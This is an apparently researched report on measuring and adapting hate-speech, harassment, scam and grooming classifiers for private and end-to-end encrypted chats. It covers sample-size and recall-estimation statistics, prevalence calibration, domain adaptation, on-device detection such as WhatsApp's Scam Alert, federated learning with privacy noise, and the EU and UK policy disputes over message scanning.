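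The best classifier's average precision ranged from 2% in Turkish to 31% in French. GPT-5.1, which is no longer among the newest models, achieved high recall only with very low precision. The classifiers were better at ranking, with about half of hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. At the average prevalence, a moderator who read those top-scoring tweets would find that only about one in 22 was hateful.

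### What these results imply for chats

If harm is about as rare in a private group chat as in public tweets, most of the messages flagged by a classifier with a false positive rate of 2% or 3% will be harmless, however well the classifier did on a research dataset.

The studies used only public tweets, so they do not show whether recall is lower in chats or how common harmful messages are there. The HateDay paper warns against generalising to other platforms. The prevalence in the Instagram messages is similar, but it comes from a small, specially selected group of teenagers.

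The main source of false alarms could also be larger or smaller in chats. Friendly swearing would give a hate speech classifier even more offensive but non-hateful messages to flag wrongly. A classifier for harmful speech in general covers more kinds of messages, so it would be right to flag some of the insults that count as false alarms in these studies.

### How many messages to label

The number of harmful messages needed to estimate recall to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately

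n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

The tester does not know r in advance, so the cautious choice is to assume r = 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 96. At the prevalence in the Instagram messages, a random sample would need roughly 18,000 messages to include 96 harmful ones. If one message in 500 were harmful, the sample would need 48,000. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples these numbers.

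Labelling 18,000 messages is slow but possible. Tonneau and colleagues assume that moderators read 100 tweets an hour. At that rate, each annotator would need 180 hours, plus time to read the earlier conversation.

With only 40 harmful messages the result is much less certain. A common way to calculate the interval is Wilson's method, which works better with small counts than simply adding and subtracting a margin. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

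(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A classifier that catches 20 of 40 harmful messages has a measured recall of 50%, with a confidence interval from 35% to 65%. If a classifier catches all 40, the simple method gives a margin of error of zero, while Wilson's interval runs from 91% to 100%.

These calculations treat messages as independent. Suppose the 96 harmful messages come from 24 quarrels with four messages each, and the classifier's results within a quarrel have a correlation of 0.5. The sample then gives only as much information as 96 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) ≈ 38 independent messages. Sampling from many groups is therefore better than reading a few groups in full.

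To compare two classifiers, the tester should look at the harmful messages on which they disagree. Suppose the first catches 14 of 40 harmful messages and the second catches 22. If the second catches the same 14 plus eight more, it is right in all eight disagreements. A split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if the two were equally good. But if the second catches 15 that the first misses, and misses seven that the first catches, a split at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time.

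### Choosing messages by score

Another method requires less labeling: testers label a larger share of the messages that are likely to be harmful, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. For example, if a classifier flags 2,000 of 100,000 messages, the tester could label 500 random flagged messages and 500 random unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2,000 | 98,000 |
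| Labelled | 500 | 500 |
| Found harmful | 50 | 2 |
| Messages that each label stands for | 4 | 196 |
| Estimated harmful messages | 200 | 392 |

Precision is 50/500 = 10%, and estimated recall is 200 / (200 + 392) = 34%. The precision figure is fairly reliable because it is based on 500 flagged messages, whereas a random sample of 1,000 messages would have contained only about 20 flagged ones.

The recall estimate is very uncertain because it depends on the two harmful messages among those not flagged. Two out of 500 is consistent with a true rate between about 0.05% and 1.4%, or between 48 and 1,408 missed messages. Recall could therefore be between about 12% and 81%, even ignoring the uncertainty in the other 50. If one of the two messages was mislabelled and actually harmless, the estimate would rise to 51%.

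*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies this problem in document searches, where lawyers need to know how many relevant documents a search has missed. Small samples tend to make recall, the share of relevant documents found, look too high. In one of Webber's examples, the true recall was 25%, but the estimates averaged 31%. If a sample happens to contain no missed documents, the estimate is 100%. Developers who test their own classifiers therefore have an incentive to label few unflagged messages, so readers need to know how many they labelled to judge the reported recall.

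Webber recommends simulating many plausible totals of harmful messages among the flagged and unflagged messages, calculating recall each time and reporting the middle 95% of the results. In the example above, this gives a recall interval of roughly 14% to 71%. Using about 20% of the labels on flagged messages and 80% on unflagged ones usually gives an interval close to the narrowest possible, but makes precision less certain. In this example, labelling 800 unflagged messages would still turn up only about three harmful ones.

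The tester can also divide messages into more than two bands by score. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) includes a simulation with ten bands and a true recall of 95%. Sampling by band reduced the spread of the recall estimates to 0.014, from 0.034 with random sampling.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, go further and, within each band, sample more heavily from the items the classifier is most likely to get wrong. They estimated overall error rates, not recall. On one image dataset, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as nearly 900 random ones. On a dataset about credit defaults, the gain was only about 40%. They warn that the method may not help if the scores predict errors very poorly.

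Classifier scores could be a poor guide to where missed harm lies in private chats. Suppose the tester splits the 98,000 unflagged messages into the 8,000 with the highest scores and the other 90,000, then labels 400 from the high-scoring group and 100 from the rest. If 16 of the 400 are harmful and none of the 100 are, estimated recall is 38%. But if even one of the 100 were harmful, such as a harmless-looking "encore!", it would represent 900 messages and lower the estimate to 14%. Sampling by score works best when the harmful messages a classifier misses still score fairly high, but a classifier that transfers badly may give them some of the lowest scores.

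A tester who compares two classifiers on the same chats can estimate the ratio of their recalls, though not the recalls themselves, by labelling only flagged messages. Both recalls have the same denominator, so their ratio depends only on how many harmful messages each classifier flags. Suppose a classifier trained on public posts flags an estimated 200 harmful messages and one trained on chats flags 300, at the same false positive rate. The first has two-thirds of the second's recall, however many harmful messages both missed.

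The tester still needs the total number of harmful messages in the chats to express the transfer loss in percentage points. If there were 400, the recalls would be 50% and 75%, a loss of 25 points. If there were 1,000, they would be 20% and 30%, a loss of 10 points.

### Correcting scores and thresholds

A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability, so that 80% of the messages with a score of 0.8 are harmful. Many classifiers are not calibrated even on their source platform. If a classifier is, its scores will usually be too high in chats where harm is rarer. The standard correction uses odds, meaning the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

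new odds = old odds × (target prevalence odds / source prevalence odds)

Suppose 30% of messages in the source data were harmful, compared with 0.5% in the chats. The overall odds of a message being harmful fall from 0.43 to 0.005, so the correction multiplies every message's odds by about 0.0117. A score of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4, which the correction reduces to 0.047, or a probability of 4.5%. Only messages that originally scored about 0.99 or higher are more likely than not to be harmful in the chats.

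The developer can then choose a threshold based on how bad each type of error is. If missing a harmful message is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should flag messages whose probability of being harmful is above 10%. In this example, those are the messages with an uncorrected score above 0.90. Applying a threshold of 0.10 to the uncorrected scores would produce far too many false alarms.

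If people review the flags, the number they can read may decide the threshold instead. The HateDay paper gives the share of all messages that a classifier flags as

share flagged = recall × prevalence / precision

If toxic-bert performed as it did on the Instagram messages, it would flag about 2% of all messages. In a service with 50,000 messages a day, reviewers would receive about 980 flagged messages daily, of which about 86 would be harmful.

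The correction requires the developer to know the prevalence in the chats. It is also valid only if harmful messages look the same on both platforms and harmless ones do too, so that only their proportions differ. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) contrasts this assumption with another common one, that messages with a given score are equally likely to be harmful on both platforms, in which case the scores need no correction. If prevalence differs between the platforms, the two assumptions cannot both be true.

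The choice between these assumptions can greatly change the estimate. Suppose toxic-bert flagged only 1% of the messages in a new set of chats. If its recall and false positive rate were the same as on the Instagram messages, it would flag 1.8% even if none were harmful, so the best estimate of prevalence would be zero. If flagged and unflagged messages were instead each as likely to be harmful as on Instagram, the estimate would be 0.45%. Wu and Resnick find that a more accurate classifier makes such estimates less sensitive to a wrong assumption.

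Both assumptions fail if the meaning of messages has shifted. In the choir's chat, Zoe's friendly "I'll kill you" might score 0.8 and the cruel "encore!" 0.01. The correction would lower these scores to 0.045 and 0.0001. Because it depends only on a message's score and never changes the order of messages, any threshold that flags "encore!" also flags Zoe's joke.

Labelled chat messages can at least show how likely a chat message with a given classifier score is to be harmful. The tester can label some messages at every score level, find the share that are harmful at each level and fit a smooth curve to those shares. Wu and Resnick point out that this works even if the tester deliberately labels more high-scoring messages, because doing so doesn't change the share that are harmful at each score.

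The curve is an average over all the chats in the sample. Messages that score 0.8 might mostly be jokes in one group and threats in another, so the tester should check a few groups separately before using the same threshold for every group.

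## Adapting a classifier and running it on encrypted chats

A developer can try to adapt a classifier using a few labelled messages from the target chats, unlabelled messages from them, or no messages from them at all. Researchers have measured the gains almost entirely on public posts. End-to-end encryption makes adaptation harder because the company that runs the app cannot collect messages to train on or to check for errors. The classifier can still run on members' phones. WhatsApp now has one that detects scams, but Meta's account of it includes no error rates.

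### Without any messages from the chats

The simplest remedy is to train on several public datasets at once. A word that signals abuse on only one platform then predicts the labels less well, so the classifier should give it less weight. In Gajewska's Polish tests, the broadly trained HerBERT-Guard recovered about 18 of the 25 points that HerBERT had lost in transfer. The evidence from private messages is weaker because Lu and colleagues trained their ensemble on pooled public data but didn't compare it with a version trained on a single dataset.

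Other methods train the classifier to rely less on platform-specific cues. CADET, built by Zhao and colleagues, divides its internal representation of a post into four parts: the writer's motivation, the target, the style and the context, which includes the platform. It uses only the motivation part to classify the post as hateful or not. During training, separate small models learn to predict the context from the other three parts, and CADET learns to make those predictions fail. It also learns to give the same answer when the style part switches between explicit and implicit hate.

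Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reword 1,000 openly hateful tweets more subtly, and kept 375 after human checks. Although CADET was trained only on explicit hate, it scored a macro F1 of 0.76 on these tweets, compared with 0.68 for the best earlier method. It is less clear which parts of CADET matter. In another test, removing the component that hides the context lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.86, yet removing it together with six others lowered F1 only to 0.89. All the tests used public or synthetic posts.

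A language model given a written policy needs no training on the target platform either. Llama 4 Scout did best on the donated Instagram messages, but its instructions had been tuned on the same collection. Results can also vary widely between datasets. ShieldGemma 2B, a small Google model made for moderation, had F1 scores from 0.28 to 0.80 when Zhao and colleagues tested it on implicit hate from four sources.

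### With unlabelled messages

BERT was first trained to predict hidden words in ordinary text. In further pretraining, the developer continues this training on unlabelled chats, before fine-tuning the model on labelled public posts. The model may learn that "hjb" appears in the same places as "shut up", which could help it catch an insult missing from the public posts. Because the chats are unlabelled, it doesn't learn directly which messages their members find harmful.

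The best-known model of this type for abuse is HateBERT, which was further pretrained on abusive Reddit posts. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it averaged an F1 of 0.60 when trained on explicit hate and tested on implicit hate, almost the same as ordinary BERT (0.59). When trained on implicit hate and tested on explicit hate, it did much worse than BERT (0.59 against 0.74). These results are a poor guide to what pretraining on chats would do, because HateBERT's extra text did not come from the platforms in the test.

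Adversarial adaptation uses unlabelled chats to train the classifier to represent public posts and private chats similarly. The classifier learns from labelled public posts while a second model learns to tell the posts from the chats. Training reverses the second model's error signal before passing it to the classifier.

Matching the representations of public posts and chat messages can backfire when harm is much rarer in the chats. If the two sets of representations had identical distributions, any classifier based on them would flag the same share of posts as of messages. Suppose 30% of the public posts are harmful and the classifier flags exactly those. It would also flag 30% of the chat messages, even if only 0.5% were harmful, so at least 98% of its flags in the chats would be wrong. The developer can avoid this by sampling public posts so that harm is as rare among them as in the chats,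 but must first estimate how rare that is.

Unlabelled messages are enough to limit false alarms, however. The false positive rate is highest when every flag is wrong, so

false positive rate ≤ share flagged / (1 − prevalence)

If the developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of chat messages, and 0.5% of messages are harmful, the false positive rate is at most about 1.005%, but recall could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

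There appear to be no published tests of further pretraining or adversarial adaptation on private group chats.

### With a few labelled messages

With a few hundred labels, the developer can fine-tune the classifier on the target platform. Ren, Zhao and Wang tried this with the Chinese classifier they had trained on COLD. They ran it on comments from the same four sites, excluding those in the test sets, and looked for errors it had made with high confidence (0.85 or more) or low confidence (0.60 or less, where 0.50 means both labels are equally likely). The high-confidence errors were mostly sarcasm and metaphor in friendly words, while the low-confidence ones mostly involved new slang.

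They chose 50 false alarms and 50 missed offensive comments per site from these. They used 320 of the 400 comments for further training and the other 80 to monitor that training. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from their published figures.

| Site | Recall before | Recall after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
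| Weibo | 34% | 61% | 11% | 33% | 0.430 | 0.535 |
| Xiaohongshu | 14% | 49% | 9% | 30% | 0.216 | 0.473 |
| Tieba | 49% | 73% | 31% | 42% | 0.545 | 0.678 |
| Zhihu | 53% | 68% | 31% | 33% | 0.561 | 0.661 |

The adapted classifier learned to detect some implicit abuse. It flagged a Tieba comment whose writer regretted not sending a funeral wreath, which "would come in handy later". It also passed a harmless comment about a game that contained the word "protect", but flagged one saying that the best protection for some women was never to be born.

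Much of the gain on Weibo came from flagging more comments of every kind. Flagging a random quarter of the previously unflagged comments would have produced the same false positive rate and a recall of 50%. A lower threshold on the old classifier might have come close to 61% recall, but Ren, Zhao and Wang did not test one. The result on Zhihu is more convincing because recall rose by 15 points and the false positive rate by only two.

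Adapting the classifier with the 320 errors raised its average F1 over the four sites from 0.438 to 0.540, but using 320 random comments lowered it to 0.372. Ren, Zhao and Wang think the classifier overfitted to the small random sample. The errors also included more offensive comments (44%, compared with 29%). When the two sets had the same size and the same share of offensive comments, F1 was 0.478 with the errors and 0.413 with the random comments, so the gain over no adaptation shrank to 0.04. These scores are averages over five training runs. The F1 scores in the table average 0.587, so they may come from an unusually good run.

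The method also needs more than 320 labels, because someone has to label a comment to know whether the classifier got it wrong. Judging by the error rates on the test sets, finding 400 errors would take over 1,000 labels, even without the confidence rule. The labels were also uncertain, as annotators agreed on 92.5% of the Zhihu comments but only 62.5% of those from Tieba.

In private chats, the missed messages would be much harder to find. Of the roughly 7,400 Instagram messages that Lu and colleagues' ensemble did not flag, 24 were harassing. At that rate, a developer would have to label about 15,000 unflagged messages to find 50 harassing ones. With fewer labels, the developer could still correct false alarms, which are easy to find among the flagged messages, and reset the threshold after training. Ren, Zhao and Wang used only public comments. The closest test on chats is the role-play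 study by Corazza and colleagues, in which public posts improved a model already trained on WhatsApp messages.

### What encryption takes away

A company that can read messages can label a random sample every few months. If recall has fallen because people have invented new insults, the sample will contain examples the classifier missed, and the company can retrain it on them. Telegram can do this for its ordinary groups, just as a company can for public posts.

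With end-to-end encryption, the company cannot sample messages. It can build a classifier from public posts or donated chats and send it to members' phones, but it cannot see what the classifier flags or misses. A classifier that worked well at launch could therefore get steadily worse without the company knowing. Each of the available substitutes provides part of the missing information.

### Scam Alert, a classifier on the phone

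WhatsApp's Scam Alert is the clearest deployed example. Meta (2026) announced the optional feature in August 2026 for a limited group of users, and Williams (2026), in *WhatsApp rolls out optional on-device Scam Alert to flag suspected scams*, reports a wider rollout in December in countries where English is widely spoken. It works as follows:

1. The user turns the feature on, and the phone downloads a model.
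2. The model scores incoming messages from people who are not in the user's contacts.
3. If a message looks like a scam, the app pauses the chat and shows a warning that the sender cannot see.
4. The user can block or report the sender, or mark the chat as trusted, which stops further warnings there.
5. A user who trusts the chat can also choose to send WhatsApp the last five messages received, to help improve the model.

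No message text leaves the phone unless the user chooses to share it. Meta trained the model on patterns in user-reported scam conversations from the app itself, so the model did not have to be adapted from public posts to private messages. It may still miss scams that victims seldom report.

Meta's account gives no recall, precision or false positive rate. But Meta says that outside researchers can obtain the exact model that runs on phones, and that a public log records every version before release. A tester with donated chats could therefore measure the model's errors independently.

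To monitor the feature, Meta collects only the number of warnings and the number of times users respond by trusting the sender or by blocking and reporting. Phones send these counts to secure hardware that combines them across many users and adds random noise, so Meta receives only approximate totals.

Suppose the totals show that after 1,000 warnings, 700 users blocked the sender, 100 marked the chat as trusted and 200 did neither. If those who responded were right, precision was between 70% and 90%, depending on how many of the other 200 warnings were correct. But a victim who believes a scammer may also mark the chat as trusted, and that would count as a false alarm. Meta calls the responses essential for measuring the false positive rate, but calculating that rate also requires the number of harmless messages the model scored, which is not among the counts Meta lists.

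Missed scams produce no warning, so recall cannot be calculated from the warning totals. If warnings fell by half, scams might have become less common, or scammers might have changed their wording. User reports from chats without a warning could help distinguish these explanations, but only where the victim recognised the scam.

Scams are probably easier to handle than harassment. A scammer often sends similar messages to many strangers and eventually has to ask for money, a password or something else of value. The model can ignore chats with known contacts, where most friendly insults occur. The recipient also has good reason to want the warning and can often judge whether it was right. In a private group, the abuser is usually someone the members know, a message like "encore!" may be the abuse, and some members may enjoy it. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect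 You on Android* describes another on-device system, which listens for scams during phone calls. Good results from either system would be weak evidence that a classifier can detect harassment among friends.

### Federated learning and the cost of privacy

A company can also train a classifier on messages that stay on people's phones. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to a sample of phones. Each phone trains the model on its own messages and returns only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The server averages these changes and repeats the process with other phones.

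The changes can still reveal something about the messages, so developers may add random noise to provide differential privacy. The definition compares training with and without one person's data. For any set S of possible trained models,

P(model in S with the data) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S without the data) + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 1 and δ is tiny, including one person's messages can make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

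*Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on grooming, in which an adult manipulates a child into sexual exploitation. The classifier scored a moving window of messages and raised a warning when enough of the last ten windows looked like grooming. The paper compared central training with federated training and three ways of adding noise. The last column is F1 multiplied by a speed score, which falls as more messages pass before the warning.

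| Training | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | F1 | F1 adjusted for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0.95 | 0.62 | 7% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Federated, no noise | 0.85 | 0.79 | 3% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Federated, noise in each text's representation | 0.64 | 0.84 | 2% | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Federated, noise during training on the phone | 0.86 | 0.70 | 4% | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Federated, noise added by the server | 0.86 | 0.76 | 3% | 0.81 | 0.63 |

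Adding noise on the server lowered F1 by only one point, but users must trust the server, which receives their changes before adding the noise. Adding noise during training on the phone lowered F1 by five points and protects each training example rather than a person's whole history. Adding noise to the text representations gives the company the least information, but it lowered F1 by nine points and recall by 21. With a stricter privacy setting, it became useless, with a speed-adjusted F1 of 0.06.

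When Chehbouni and colleagues set both models to a false positive rate of 1%, central training had slightly higher recall than federated training without noise (0.83, compared with 0.78), but federated training gave faster warnings. They chose the thresholds on the test set, so these results are probably a little optimistic. Federated training seems to beat central training when the false positive rates aren't matched, but the two models flagged at different rates in that comparison.

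The chats also differ from those in a private group. The grooming examples are conversations between predators and adults posing as children to catch them, and the harmless examples come from chatrooms where strangers meet. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that the decoys often tried to get predators to be explicit, which real children would not do. The data includes no harmless chats among relatives and friends, so the false positive rate on those chats could be quite different.

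Federated learning trains the classifier on users' phones, but someone still has to label the messages. Most phones would have no examples of grooming, so the researchers gave every simulated user a small balanced set of public examples. A model trained on those alone had a false positive rate of 24%. For real labels, they suggest user reports, but note that a victim may trust the abuser and not report anything. The same problem would arise with harassment, and a bully's phone could also supply wrong labels.

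### Reports and forwarding counts

User reports are the only substitute that regularly gives the company message text, and some apps now prompt users for them. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Rolls Out New Scam Alerts Across Facebook, WhatsApp, and Messenger*, Messenger warns users about suspicious chats and asks whether they want to share recent messages for an AI review. This should produce more examples than waiting for complaints, but it collects only chats that the first detector flagged, so a company that retrained on these alone would keep getting better at detecting the scams it already catches.

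An app can count forwards without anyone reading the messages. The counts can show that a text is spreading quickly, and the app can use them to label or limit mass forwards in any language. They cannot distinguish a hateful rumour from a popular recipe, and they miss abuse written for a single group. A sudden change in forwarding is a reason to look for new reports, but it does not measure the classifier's recall.

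### The dispute over scanning private messages

Governments and child protection groups want companies to scan private messages mainly to find child sexual abuse. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that Europol's director warned of serious consequences for investigations when an EU exemption allowing voluntary scanning was about to expire in 2026. Opponents argue that scanning everyone's messages is mass surveillance, even if the software runs on the phone. False accusations can also do great harm. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a father who was investigated after he sent pictures of his naked toddler to a doctor.

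How many errors are tolerable depends on what happens after the classifier flags a message. A warning that only the recipient sees can be wrong fairly often, since the recipient can dismiss it. A report to the police needs a far lower false positive rate and a person to check it before it is sent.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on whose messages the company scans. Suppose a grooming classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 10,000 is grooming, fewer than one in 100 flags will be correct. If a court limits the search to suspects and one in ten of their conversations is grooming, about 90% of flags will be correct.

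This choice is central to the EU negotiations described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026). At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament wants searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. Software can find known images by matching them against a list, but detecting new images and grooming requires a classifier, so the governments' version would probably produce many more false alarms.

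An interim regulation allows voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028 but excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. As of 1 December 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded these messages from the permanent law too, with further talks due on 8 December. The interim regulation covers scanning for child sexual abuse, so a company could not rely on it to scan for insults or hate speech.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, require a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse content, including in private messages. The technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy, but a classifier could meet them when tested on public posts and still fail on private chats.

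If a company can read messages, its staff can check the flagged ones and count the false alarms. To count the harmful messages the classifier missed, they would have to read a random sample of innocent people's conversations, which is part of what opponents object to. On an encrypted app, an outside tester needs a copy of the classifier and chats from people who consent. Scam Alert's model is published, and data donation is the most practical way to get the chats.
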